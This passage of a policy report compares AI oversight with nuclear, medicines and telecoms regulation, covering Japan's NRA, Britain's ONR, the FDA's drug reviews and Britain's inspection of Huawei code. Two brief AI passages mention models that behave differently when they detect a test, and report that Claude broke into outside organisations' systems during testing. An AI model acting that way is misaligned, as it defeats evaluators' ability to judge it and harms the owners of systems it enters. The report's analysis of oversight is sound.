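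Two years later the IAEA sent 19 senior regulators from 17 countries to review the result. The IAEA then announced that the NRA had shown independence and transparency but needed stronger technical competence as Japan prepared to restart reactors. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) advised the NRA to attract competent and experienced staff and to develop its existing staff through training, research and work with other countries. Many of the NRA's staff had come from the old regulator and brought their habits and knowledge with them.

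The reviewers based part of their advice on an IAEA rule that applies well beyond nuclear power. A regulator may take outside advice, but it must have "adequate core competence to make informed decisions" and be able to assess both that advice and what companies submit. The rule makes being an intelligent customer an international requirement. By this standard, NISA's reliance on JNES was a weakness, however good JNES may have been.

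The way the NRA organised its work also wasted some of its expertise. Its divisions worked in isolation, with separate teams and procedures for the two main types of reactor. The IAEA reviewers found that it had no way to track how much time its staff spent on inspections or on reviewing designs. Without this information, an organisation can tell that it is short of specialists but will struggle to work out how many it needs and in which fields.

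Inspection was the clearest weakness. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who led the review, said that Japan's rigid system gave inspectors too little freedom to react and that they should be able to go anywhere in any plant at any time. A Japanese regulator who assisted the team said that the IAEA had also raised inspection as an issue in 2007 and that Japan had never acted on it (Claims Journal, *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety*, 2016).

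This time Japan acted on the IAEA's advice. After receiving 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, the Nuclear Regulation Authority drafted a bill to change the inspection system and began working to recruit and develop staff. Insurance Journal's *Japan Aims to Beef up Nuke Safety Check Competency After Bad Review* (2016) reports that it also planned to nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training. A new inspection system based on the American one started in the 2020 financial year. World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* reports that IAEA reviewers who returned in January 2020 found that Japan had strengthened its inspections, but still wanted improvements in transport safety and in protecting workers from radiation.

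The Asia Pacific Initiative was less impressed. It thought that Japan had learned well from the accident in redesigning its institutions, but that the old system's habits still shaped daily work. Charles Casto, a former senior official at the US regulator, told its researchers in 2019 that Japanese inspectors were still acting as auditors, whereas true regulators "use and add wisdom". In one example, NRA examiners wanted operators to chain down the fire engines and power-supply trucks that plants keep on high ground for emergencies. The chains would stop an earthquake from toppling the vehicles, but would also delay crews who needed to drive them away.

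The complaint about this strictness came from a TEPCO executive, who had an obvious interest in making the regulator look petty. But it is easy to check whether a truck could topple, and it takes more experience to weigh that risk against a delay in cooling a reactor. Inspectors who are unsure of their judgement will tend to prefer the easier check. Inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the NRA also had to win back public trust after 2011, and strictness was a visible way to do it.

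Japan thus strengthened its nuclear regulator's independence faster than its competence. It changed the law in 2012, and by 2016 foreign regulators were describing the NRA as independent. But eight years after its creation, the NRA was only starting to use an inspection system that relied on inspectors' own judgement.

### Pay and the British inspectorate

Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which began work in 1960 and joined the Health and Safety Executive in 1975, mostly recruited experienced engineers and scientists who then stayed in nuclear safety. Fulton's complaint about officials who moved on after two or three years hardly applied to them. They also had real authority, because nobody could run a nuclear site without a licence from the regulator.

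The British nuclear inspectorate's problem was recruitment. By 2008 companies were planning the first new British reactors in a generation and hiring the same kinds of people as the inspectorate, at higher salaries than civil service pay scales allowed. A regulator looking for someone with ten years' experience of reactor control systems is competing for a few hundred people at most, and it cannot train a replacement in a year.

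The government responded by taking the inspectorate out of the ordinary civil service structure. In April 2011 the inspectorate became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate agency within the Health and Safety Executive. In April 2014 ONR became a public corporation with its own board and more freedom over recruitment and pay. AISI has needed exemptions from the normal pay rules for similar reasons. ONR now has more than 600 staff, and the companies it regulates pay most of its costs. About six years passed between the first signs of the shortage and the creation of the corporation, a tolerable delay in an industry where building a power station takes a decade.

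Charging the industry for its regulation makes it easier to pay specialists properly, but it can also look like a return to regulatory capture. The usual safeguard is that companies must pay regardless of what the regulator concludes. Recruiting from industry raises a similar worry about staff moving between the regulator and the companies it regulates. Britain has largely accepted this risk because nearly everyone who understands reactors well learned by working for an organisation that designs, builds or runs them.

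A company that wants to build or operate a reactor has to write its own safety case, showing that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR's inspectors then compare the case with ONR's published Safety Assessment Principles. They cannot check every calculation, so they choose a sample, concentrating on the parts where an error would matter most. An inspector might start with the claim that a reactor will shut down after a certain fault and trace it through the design of the equipment to the test results. If the evidence is incomplete, the company has to supply more or change the design.

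The assessment of the EPR, the French design now under construction at Hinkley Point C, shows what this can achieve. In 2009 the inspectors objected that the computer systems for running the reactor were too closely connected to those for protecting it in an emergency, so that one failure might disable both. The designers separated the systems further and added a backup that did not depend on computers. The assessment ran from 2007 to the end of 2012. An official on a Japanese-style posting would have seen less than half of it, and might have left before finding out whether the designers' changes were adequate.

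ONR uses contractors for some of this work, for instance to repeat a company's calculations with different software. Its own inspectors set the question, judge how far to rely on the answer and sign the assessment. In the case of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, by contrast, those responsible accepted a contractor's safety case that had missed a fatal fire risk. ONR can use contractors for extra staff and unusual skills only because it employs people who know the same field well enough to recognise poor work.

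### Moving inspectors between plants in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975, had about 2,800 staff at the start of 2025. Since the late 1970s it has placed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually two or more at each site. The inspectors work on site every day, can enter any part of the plant, and attend the operator's meetings. They learn things that do not appear in the operator's written submissions, such as which pump keeps breaking and whether the night shift reports it.

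An inspector who works among a company's employees every day may come to see things their way, so the commission limits inspectors to seven years at one plant. Japan's 2009 Cabinet policy addresses the same risk, but the commission's inspectors normally move to another plant or a regional office, so the commission keeps most of what they have learned. Rotation does much less damage when people stay in the same field after they stop overseeing a particular company.

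Japan also had officials living near its plants before 2011, so on-site presence alone cannot explain the American system's advantage. Japanese inspectors checked what the rules specified, and many officials around them were new to the subject. Casto, by contrast, had risen through the ranks of nuclear regulation and could compare one operator with another.

The commission also has its own research office, which Congress provided for in the law that created the commission. The office develops computer models of reactor accidents and pays for experiments, so the commission can check a company's predictions against its own. The commission also needs this work because, when it wants an existing plant to go beyond what the law considers adequate protection, it must show that the safety benefit justifies the cost. The Asia Pacific Initiative notes that Japan's regulator rarely had to reason this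 way. Because the American commission must defend its figures to the industry's own engineers, it has a strong reason to employ people who can produce them.

Few countries could copy an organisation of this size. Even US regulators and operators, who already had decades of experience, took several years to become comfortable with the inspection system that Japan later borrowed.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

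AI officials know less than the developers they oversee, just as NISA knew less than the plant operators. A developer can present a reassuring result that leaves out the main danger, as the Japanese operators did with tsunamis. An evaluation has a similar gap if it measures only how a model behaves when it detects signs of a test. An official who moved from transport policy last year is unlikely to notice either omission.

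The case against short postings is a little different for AI. In nuclear power, officials left before a review had finished. An AI review may last only a few weeks, so someone on a two-year posting would see many of them. But they would not know from memory which risks a developer had earlier called low, what it had promised to fix before its next model, and whether it did. Two or three years of this knowledge would be valuable in such a young field, and rotation would lose it at about the point when it became useful.

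Nuclear experience also stays useful for longer. Reactors run for 40 years or more with the same basic design, so an engineer who understood one in 2005 still understands most of it today. A machine learning specialist who stopped doing technical work in 2023 would now be badly out of date. Keeping AI specialists in post is therefore not enough to keep their skills current. The NRA has placed some of its staff with a national nuclear research group to maintain their skills. An AI body would need to give its specialists regular research or testing work for the same reason, and probably much more of it than the NRA provides.

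Nuclear regulators can also rely on standards that their predecessors worked out. The IAEA usually takes two to three years to write a safety standard, which then remains useful for many years. In AI, two to three years would cover several generations of models, and even a test as recent as AISI's Zero Energy is no longer hard. A new ONR inspector can learn the job partly by reading the assessment principles and watching colleagues apply them. An AI specialist often has to work out what makes a good test while running it, which makes it harder to train newcomers and more damaging to lose someone who already knows how.

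Nuclear engineers can put a rough number on safety. In 2013 the NRA adopted a goal that a release of radioactive caesium about a hundredth the size of Fukushima's should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. For a fleet of 50 reactors, this means less than once in 20,000 years. Such a rate is too low to confirm by observation, so analysts estimate it from how often pumps, valves and people fail. The NRA is wary of judging plants by these estimates because they are very uncertain for earthquakes and other natural events.

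AI has no comparable record of failures in standard parts, and developers have not agreed on what rate of harm would be acceptable. Officials therefore cannot look up whether a "low" risk is low enough, and AI oversight depends even more on individual judgement than nuclear regulation does. Japan's inspectors were still struggling to make such judgements years after the accident, even though the nuclear field has far better data and changes much more slowly.

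## Making the company prove safety: the experience of medicines regulators

A medicines regulator handles far more products than a nuclear regulator and has only months to spend on each. It manages because the law makes the company do the work of proof. Nobody may sell a new drug until its maker has supplied evidence, in a form the regulator prescribes, that the drug is safe and does what the maker says. The regulator's staff then judge this evidence without having to produce it themselves.

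This greatly reduces the money and expertise a government needs. A large drug trial can take years and thousands of patients, while a small team can check a well-documented trial for faults in a few months. The rule also makes the company bear the consequences of missing evidence. Its drug stays off the market without that evidence, so the company has a strong reason to get it.

### How the United States moved the burden of proof

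The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, let companies sell drugs without prior approval. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how officials had to show that a label was false before they could take a drug off the market. When the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false promises of a cure, Congress banned those too, but only where the seller intended to defraud. A former shirt salesman later sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The jury found in his favor even though the government produced death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

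In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and 107 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. They had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, not to be confused with the British officials' union of that name). But if the FDA did not act within a set period, the drug was approved automatically.

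The thalidomide case showed how much then depended on one reviewer. The American company Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell the drug as a sleeping pill, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. Kelsey thought the safety evidence too thin and told Merrell its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. She did this repeatedly for more than a year, while the company pressed her to approve the drug. In early 1961 she noticed a letter in a British medical journal linking thalidomide to nerve damage, and asked whether it was safe in pregnancy. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects in thousands of babies.

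In the terms used earlier for AI, Kelsey could tell that the safety claim was weak but could not show that it was false, because she had not discovered the birth defects. She needed pharmacology to see the gap in the evidence, and the law let her leave the work of filling it to the company. Japan's nuclear officials, by contrast, could only ask the owners of existing reactors to meet a new standard.

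The 1938 law still had serious gaps. While Kelsey held up the application, Merrell gave thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, and a small number of American babies were harmed. In October 1962 Congress required each drug to have specific approval from the FDA and called for rules on testing drugs in people. Companies also had to show that their drugs worked, using "adequate and well-controlled studies".

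| Law | Who had to prove what | If the government did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | The government, that the label was false | The drug stayed on sale |
| 1938 | The company, that the drug was safe | The drug went on sale after the deadline |
| 1962 | The company, that the drug was safe and effective | The drug stayed off the market |

The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for decades, although no one had been required to find out whether they worked.

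### Reputation as a source of power

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the law explains only part of the FDA's influence, and that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of the main limits on it. A company that expects reviewers to find flaws in its trial has a reason to run a better trial. Politicians are also slower to overrule the agency's refusal to approve a drug if voters trust its reviewers. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said that the public believes the agency "generally 'gets it right'".

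Kelsey's refusal greatly strengthened that belief. Newspapers reported the story in the summer of 1962, President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress passed the stronger law within months. But a reputation for vigilance also encourages caution. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, identifiable victims can testify to Congress, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one.

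*Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, praised the history but found it less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do. The effects of the FDA's reputation are also hard to separate from those of its legal powers, because the agency became famous and gained its veto in the same year. Carpenter's account is most convincing on how the FDA used its powers, since other regulators with strong formal powers have been much more timid.

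Leadership turnover is now testing the FDA's reputation. In May 2026 the commissioner resigned, and within days the heads of its drug centre and its biologics centre (which covers vaccines) lost their posts. Drug Topics (2026) warned that the appearance of political interference could weaken the agency's authority on evidence. In December the agency was again under an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner (Gardner, 2026). A new AI body would have to earn a similar reputation through its own findings, and could lose it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its specialists.

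### Britain's part-time experts

In June 1963 the British government responded to thalidomide by setting up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, a group of professors led by Sir Derrick Dunlop, a physician. Its members kept their university and hospital jobs and had a small staff. The committee had no legal power over companies, but the industry's trade associations promised that their member companies would not test or sell a new drug against its advice.

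The arrangement gave a health department run by generalists some of the best medical judgement in the country, almost immediately and at little cost. The voluntary promise worked well enough to last until the Medicines Act 1968 replaced it with licensing. Ministers became the licensing authority, and a successor to Dunlop's committee advised them.

But the committee's members were busy professors, and an application could run to many volumes, so doctors and pharmacists in the health department's Medicines Division read the applications first. *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987), an official review by John Evans and Peter Cunliffe, reported that the division's workload had been rising for years. They thought the system basically sound, but warned that unnecessary delay kept useful medicines from patients and used up time on the companies' patents.

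The companies wanted a better-staffed regulator and offered to pay for all of it. They complained that the Treasury was resisting exemptions from normal civil service salaries. The minister promised to appoint a director first and make the main changes in time for the 1989-90 financial year (Hansard, 1988).

The new Medicines Control Agency took over the division's medical, pharmaceutical and administrative staff. A minister told Parliament that its director came from outside the civil service after an open competition (Hansard, 1990). From April 1989 companies paid nearly all the agency's costs through licence and inspection fees (Hansard, 1989).

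The agency soon became faster. It assessed new active substances in a mean of 51 days, with fewer staff than the year before, according to The Pharma Letter's *UK Medicines Control Agency report for 1995-96*. The figure comes from the agency's own annual report and does not measure the quality of the assessments. *The changing scene of the regulation of medicines in the UK* (2003) reports that by then the agency had about 600 staff, mostly scientists trained in medicine or pharmacy, and drew 95% of its income from licensing fees.

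The agency still had problems after leaving the department. The National Audit Office's *Safety, Quality, Efficacy* (2003) noted that it had worked with potentially conflicting aims, to help industry and to protect public health. The Office's *Medicines Control Agency Management Report* (2003) described difficulties in recruiting and keeping staff, and said weak personnel management had not helped. In April 2003 the agency merged with the medical devices regulator to become the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The new body kept an outside expert committee for advice while its own staff did the daily reading, an arrangement that has lasted.

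### Inside a drug review

In the United States, the FDA becomes involved long before a company applies to sell a drug. Before testing the drug on people, the company must submit its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trials. The FDA reviews the plan, and so does a board of scientists and lay members at the hospital or university involved. Early trials measure side effects and help set the dose, and later ones compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Companies usually agree with the FDA in advance on what the main trials will measure, so that they cannot pick the best-looking result afterwards.

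The application to sell the drug contains data on individual patients as well as the company's summary. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review, and then divides the work among specialists:

- A physician reads the trials and weighs the benefits against the harms.
- A statistician reruns the main analyses from the patient data.
- A toxicologist examines the animal studies.
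- Chemists assess how the company makes the drug.
- Inspectors visit factories and some of the places that ran the trials.

The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that period begins after the initial 60 days. Senior scientists or doctors normally sign the decision, so the people with the power to refuse a drug have usually done similar work themselves. The engineers described by the Fulton Committee, by contrast, were shut out of decisions on their own projects. According to the FDA's *Jobs in Oncology/Hematology*, its cancer office recruits surgeons, paediatricians and radiation specialists as well as other cancer doctors.

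For difficult cases, the FDA can call an advisory committee of outside doctors and statisticians, often with a patient representative. The members question the company and the FDA's reviewers in public and then vote, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote. In November 2020, a committee was far from convinced by the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The FDA approved it the following June because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although it was unclear whether this would help patients.

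*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that officials seem to have worked out this route with Biogen, though they had told the committee something different. Three committee members resigned in protest. The committee could not stop the decision, but it had met in public, so everyone could see that the FDA had gone against its advisers.

### What company fees bought

By 1992 the FDA had a large backlog of drug applications. That year Congress let it charge drug companies for reviews, and in return the FDA committed to targets for finishing them. The staff working on new drug reviews grew from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, an FDA white paper. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that industry paid for 27% of the FDA's scientific review budget for branded and generic drugs in 1993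 and 75% in 2017.

GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the fees had paid for more reviewers and that approval times had fallen for both priority and standard drugs. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that every 100 additional staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. The size of the budget appeared to matter much more than whether companies or taxpayers provided it.

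The effect of adding staff must shrink at some point. If every hundred people added had shortened reviews by 3.3 months, the 1,226 added by 2004 would have cut 40 months from each review, more than a typical review took before the fees. But the finding is useful to a government worried about being seen to take a developer's money, because it suggests that the same reviewers would work as quickly if they were paid from public funds.

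The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that companies had withdrawn a higher proportion of drugs for safety reasons since the fee law, though the size of the difference depended on the years compared. Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014), a campaign newsletter, discusses a study of black-box warnings, the strongest warnings on American drug labels. Within 16 years of approval, about 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the fee law had received a new black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21 of every 100 approved before it. Reviewers working faster may have missed more dangers, but the FDA may also have become more willing to issue warnings, or better at spotting harm in drugs already on sale.

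Researchers have tried to get round this problem by looking at deadlines. If reviewers rush to meet a deadline, drugs approved just before it should have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. One comparison found that they did, but FDA analysts disputed the result using the agency's own records. Any danger probably comes more from the deadline than from the fee. A government could charge developers for testing without promising an answer by a particular day.

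Fees did not protect the FDA from losing staff. According to the FDA's *Net Hiring Data (FY 2023-2027)*, the number of employees at its drug centre fell by almost a fifth, from 6,044 at the end of September 2024 to 4,888 at the end of December 2025. In the 2025 financial year the centre lost 1,219 people and hired 126. Companies were still paying for reviews, but the government had cut jobs and offered early retirement across the agency.

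The FDA nevertheless met nearly all its deadlines for the 53 novel drugs it approved in 2025, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, from the consultancy The FDA Group. But counting only approved drugs leaves out any application still overdue at the end of the year, and many reviews were well advanced before the staff left.

According to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026), the FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies by November 2026, and companies were finding the agency harder to deal with. An understaffed agency will usually protect work with published deadlines. Early advice to companies, training and research are easier to put off, and the damage from delaying them takes longer to show.

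### Where reviewers go next

Drug companies are natural employers for people who have spent years judging drug applications. This movement of staff between regulator and industry, known as the revolving door, could make reviewers go easy on companies that might later hire them. It could also make them work harder, since companies want to hire people who can find the weak points in an application.

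Vinay Prasad and Jeffrey Bien, two doctors in Oregon, traced 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs through LinkedIn and other public records. WUSF, a Florida public radio station, reported in 2016 that 26 of them had left the agency and that 15 of those later worked or consulted for drug companies. Those 15 were 58% of the reviewers who left and 27% of all 55. In a Q&A with *The Scientist*, Prasad suggested that the prospect of such a job might make reviewers keener "to be agreeable, to get along".

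The study found no impropriety, but it could not have shown whether the prospect of an industry job changed reviewers' decisions, because Prasad and Bien did not compare how the reviewers who went to industry had treated applications with how their colleagues had. In 2025 Prasad himself moved from university medicine to running the FDA's biologics centre.

Outside advisers may have similar incentives. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a count of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals, 66 of whom received payments from drug companies. Rules against conflicts of interest at the time of an advisory meeting do not cover later payments. But companies pay many American doctors, often just for a meal, so the count alone does not show that they were rewarding a vote.

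Financial regulation provides some evidence for the more optimistic theory. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. They measured how much money the lawyers recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the lawyers named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers who later left for private law firms had pursued their cases harder, which fits the idea that they were showing future employers what they could do.

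Trial lawyers win or lose in public, so being tough advertises their skill to future employers. Much of a drug reviewer's work happens inside a team, and the company may mainly notice whether the reviewer was helpful. The SEC result may therefore apply best to AI bodies that publish technical work under their specialists' names. *Rethinking revolving door research* accepts that moves between government and industry can spread skills in both directions, but warns that without safeguards they let companies influence policy. A ban on leaving for industry would also deter many of the people a government most needs to hire.

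### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, wants AI companies to face an FDA-style approval process (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Medicine has a large advantage over AI here because specialists in different countries broadly agree that a good drug trial has a comparison group, assigns patients at random and measures an outcome chosen in advance. AI evaluations have no such agreed design, and the tester's budget alone can change the result.

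AI also lacks an agreed scale of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for federal agencies to publish one within six months, which would be very quick compared with the decades it took to settle how to test drugs.

Immature methods do not rule out approval, though. Congress made drug companies prove safety in 1938, when well-controlled trials were rare. Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told Meadows that such trials were still developing before 1962 and that the FDA's enforcement of that year's law did much to make them standard. Companies learned to run better trials partly because they could not sell drugs without them. A similar rule for AI might speed up the science of evaluation, but in the early years officials would approve or refuse models on evidence that many specialists thought poor.

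An AI model is also harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, and the FDA approves it for stated uses. But a developer can change a model's tools and safeguards after release, and people use the same model to write poems and to attack computer networks. Carpenter himself has doubts about copying the FDA too simply, and in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) he and Carson Ezell cite the difficulty of defining the product and deep uncertainty about the harm it might do.

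A drug also does no harm while it sits in a warehouse, but an AI model can do damage before its release, as Claude did when it broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The FDA's ten months would be a very long time in AI, where AISI had four days to test the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Approval of frontier models would have to begin during development, much as the FDA reviews a drug company's plans before the first human trial.

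Few governments have the power to block a model before its release. China requires companies to register public-facing generative AI services before launch. The EU can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks its rules, but does not have to approve one beforehand, and Britain has no licensing system for frontier models. In July 2026 the US government was close to finishing a framework for pre-release review that it described as voluntary, although Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, notes doubts about whether it was voluntary. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider requiring approval for frontier AI, but sets out groundwork they should do first.

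Dunlop's committee shows that a voluntary system can work for some years. It helped that people still remembered thalidomide and that the National Health Service was the main customer for the companies' products. An AI developer facing a rival's launch has more to lose by waiting than those companies did. The FDA's statisticians receive data on every patient because the company cannot sell its drug without handing them over. A government that cannot refuse a release has to negotiate for information and gets only what the developer agrees to share.

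## Access to the product: telecom equipment and AI models

Telecoms regulators can legally require companies to provide the kind of information that most governments can only request from AI developers. This power has often been less useful than it sounds, because the companies compile the figures and regulators struggle to check them. Britain went further when it became worried about Chinese equipment in its phone networks, and arranged for vetted experts to read the manufacturer's source code.

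### Regulators and the operators' own figures

Britain privatised British Telecom (BT) in 1984 and created the Office of Telecommunications (Oftel) to regulate it. Oftel was a small department in which economists, accountants, lawyers and engineers worked alongside career civil servants. Its first director general, Bryan Carsberg, was a professor of accounting. Its best-known tool was a price cap, which initially limited yearly rises in BT's main charges to three percentage points below inflation.

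To set the next cap, Oftel had to estimate how far BT could reduce its costs, and BT held most of the evidence. At first, BT's accounts did not separate the costs of each part of the business. Oftel later made BT produce separate accounts, and Oftel's consultants compared BT with local telephone companies in the United States. They could do this because American regulators already made those companies report their costs in a standard form.

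Ofcom, which replaced Oftel in December 2003, can fine companies that answer its formal questions inaccurately. In July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million for supplying wrong figures about the use of its parental controls. Ofcom learned of the mistake because TikTok reported it. The threat of a fine gives companies good reason to check their answers but does not help the regulator recognise wrong ones.

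The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) employs a similar mix of economists, lawyers and engineers. For years it mapped broadband coverage from forms that operators filled in themselves. One small company wrongly reported that it offered fast broadband in areas with about 62 million residents, and the FCC used the claim in a draft national report in 2019. Free Press, an advocacy group, noticed the error.

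FCC engineers did better when they collected their own data. The FCC planned to allocate rural subsidies using 4G coverage maps filed by mobile operators. Its staff drove almost 10,000 miles to test three operators' maps, and reported in December 2019 that only about 62% of their tests reached the minimum speed the maps predicted. The FCC dropped its plan to use the maps.

The engineers did not need an operator's permission, because anyone can measure a phone signal from a public road. But inspecting a mobile mast from the road cannot reveal whether its software has a flaw that would let a foreign government shut the mast down.

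### How Britain came to inspect Huawei's code

In 2003 BT told officials that Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, was interested in supplying part of BT's £10 billion network upgrade. According to a 2013 parliamentary report, the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure*, officials did not tell ministers until 2006, a year after BT signed the contract. Intelligence officials thought the Chinese state might be able to use flaws in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic.

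Other operators then began buying from Huawei, and the government persuaded the company to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who were all British nationals. The director was a former deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and controlled the centre's budget and hiring.

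The government used security vetting to decide who could work at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC). Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until they had it. In 2017 three people who had already started work failed the vetting and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

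Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre, and was uneasy about Huawei checking itself. GCHQ replied that Huawei's employees could use internal tools that the company almost never showed to outsiders, such as its database of known defects. The committee was unconvinced, because Huawei's commercial reasons for keeping these tools from other firms would not apply to GCHQ. It recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff. It also found that Huawei had begun releasing all the code the centre needed only in March 2012, and that two of the five operators using Huawei equipment did not use the centre.

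Kim Darroch, the UK National Security Adviser, then reviewed the arrangement and concluded in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) that the staff should remain Huawei employees. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated access for anyone else. But GCHQ would now lead the appointment of senior staff, and a new Oversight Board would supervise the centre.

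A senior GCHQ official chaired the board from early 2014, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and members from government departments and phone companies. GCHQ had the final say if the members disagreed, and it reviewed the staff's technical competence each year. The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

The auditors found only minor problems, such as missing paperwork. The centre gave stronger evidence of its independence when it later exposed serious faults in its owner's products. Its staff may still have held something back, but a captured centre is unlikely to have produced the 2018 and 2019 reports.

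### Why the centre could give only limited assurance

Programmers write software as source code, which other programs convert into a binary, the form that the equipment runs. An inspector who reads source code learns about a network only if that code produced the binary installed there. The usual check is to rebuild the binary from the source code and compare it with the installed one.

The HCSEC Oversight Board was still satisfied in its report *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the centre's work showed the risks to be "sufficiently mitigated". A year later it gave only "limited assurance". Huawei's software build process was not repeatable, so the centre could not trace the code it had read to the equipment in British networks. The same fault appeared across the company's product lines. Huawei also relied on outside software whose long-term support would end in 2020,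 although many of the products containing it would stay in service longer.

By mid-2018 the centre and Huawei had, with much effort, made one of four trial products rebuildable, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their systems. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, work on the other products had by then exposed deeper faults in how Huawei built its software.

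The code was also poor. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used security library. A later version had only six, but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so an inspector who searched for the safe name would have been falsely reassured. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

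Some of the best evidence came from seeing Huawei's records directly. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei explained how it tracked the components in its software. Officials from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, then chose OpenSSL as an example and had engineers search the live development database. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions of OpenSSL, including some with known flaws. Officials would not have learned this from Huawei's description of the process alone.

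The centre had skilled researchers, whom the NCSC called world-class. It had 38 staff at the end of 2018, and that year it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. It met the NCSC's target of examining each relevant product at least every two years, on average. Better experts could have found more flaws, but they could not have confirmed that the code they examined was the code running in the network while Huawei's build process was unrepeatable.

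Huawei (2019) responded that the 2019 report confirmed that its equipment had no "backdoors", meaning hidden ways in. But the NCSC had said that it did not believe the defects it had found were the result of Chinese state interference. That is reassuring about the known defects, but it could not show that there was nothing else to find. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2008 that nobody could read more than a million lines of code and be confident of finding everything.

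Access also did not oblige Huawei to act on what the centre found. The centre described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei rejected its findings at the time. After the board demanded a plan, the company promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. The board noted that this was only a proposed budget for activities Huawei had yet to specify.

### What the government did next

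In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and limit its share of the rest. The NCSC still thought it could manage the risk. In May, however, the United States tightened its sanctions, which would force Huawei to redesign equipment without American chip technology. According to *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, the NCSC concluded that it would be very difficult to be sure the redesigned products were secure enough.

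On 14 July the government banned new Huawei equipment from 5G networks after the end of the year and ordered existing equipment to be removed by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure* reports that the government accepted billions in costs and a significant delay to 5G. The Intelligence and Security Committee had pointed out in 2013 that ministers could have considered asking Parliament for better powers if officials had consulted them about BT's contract.

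The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* states that the board had no input into these decisions, but the centre's work probably still influenced them. In 2019 the NCSC could offer even limited assurance only because it understood the defects in the existing equipment fairly well. The sanctions meant it would have to start again with new products from a company whose engineering it did not trust.

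By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed many of the specific faults, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* found no overall improvement in quality that year. The board also complained that a contractual matter, which arose from uncertainty over a new telecoms security bill, had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The bill became law in 2021 and gave ministers clearer powers to restrict a supplier's equipment. For the previous decade, the inspections had depended on an agreement with Huawei.

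### Testing AI models by agreement

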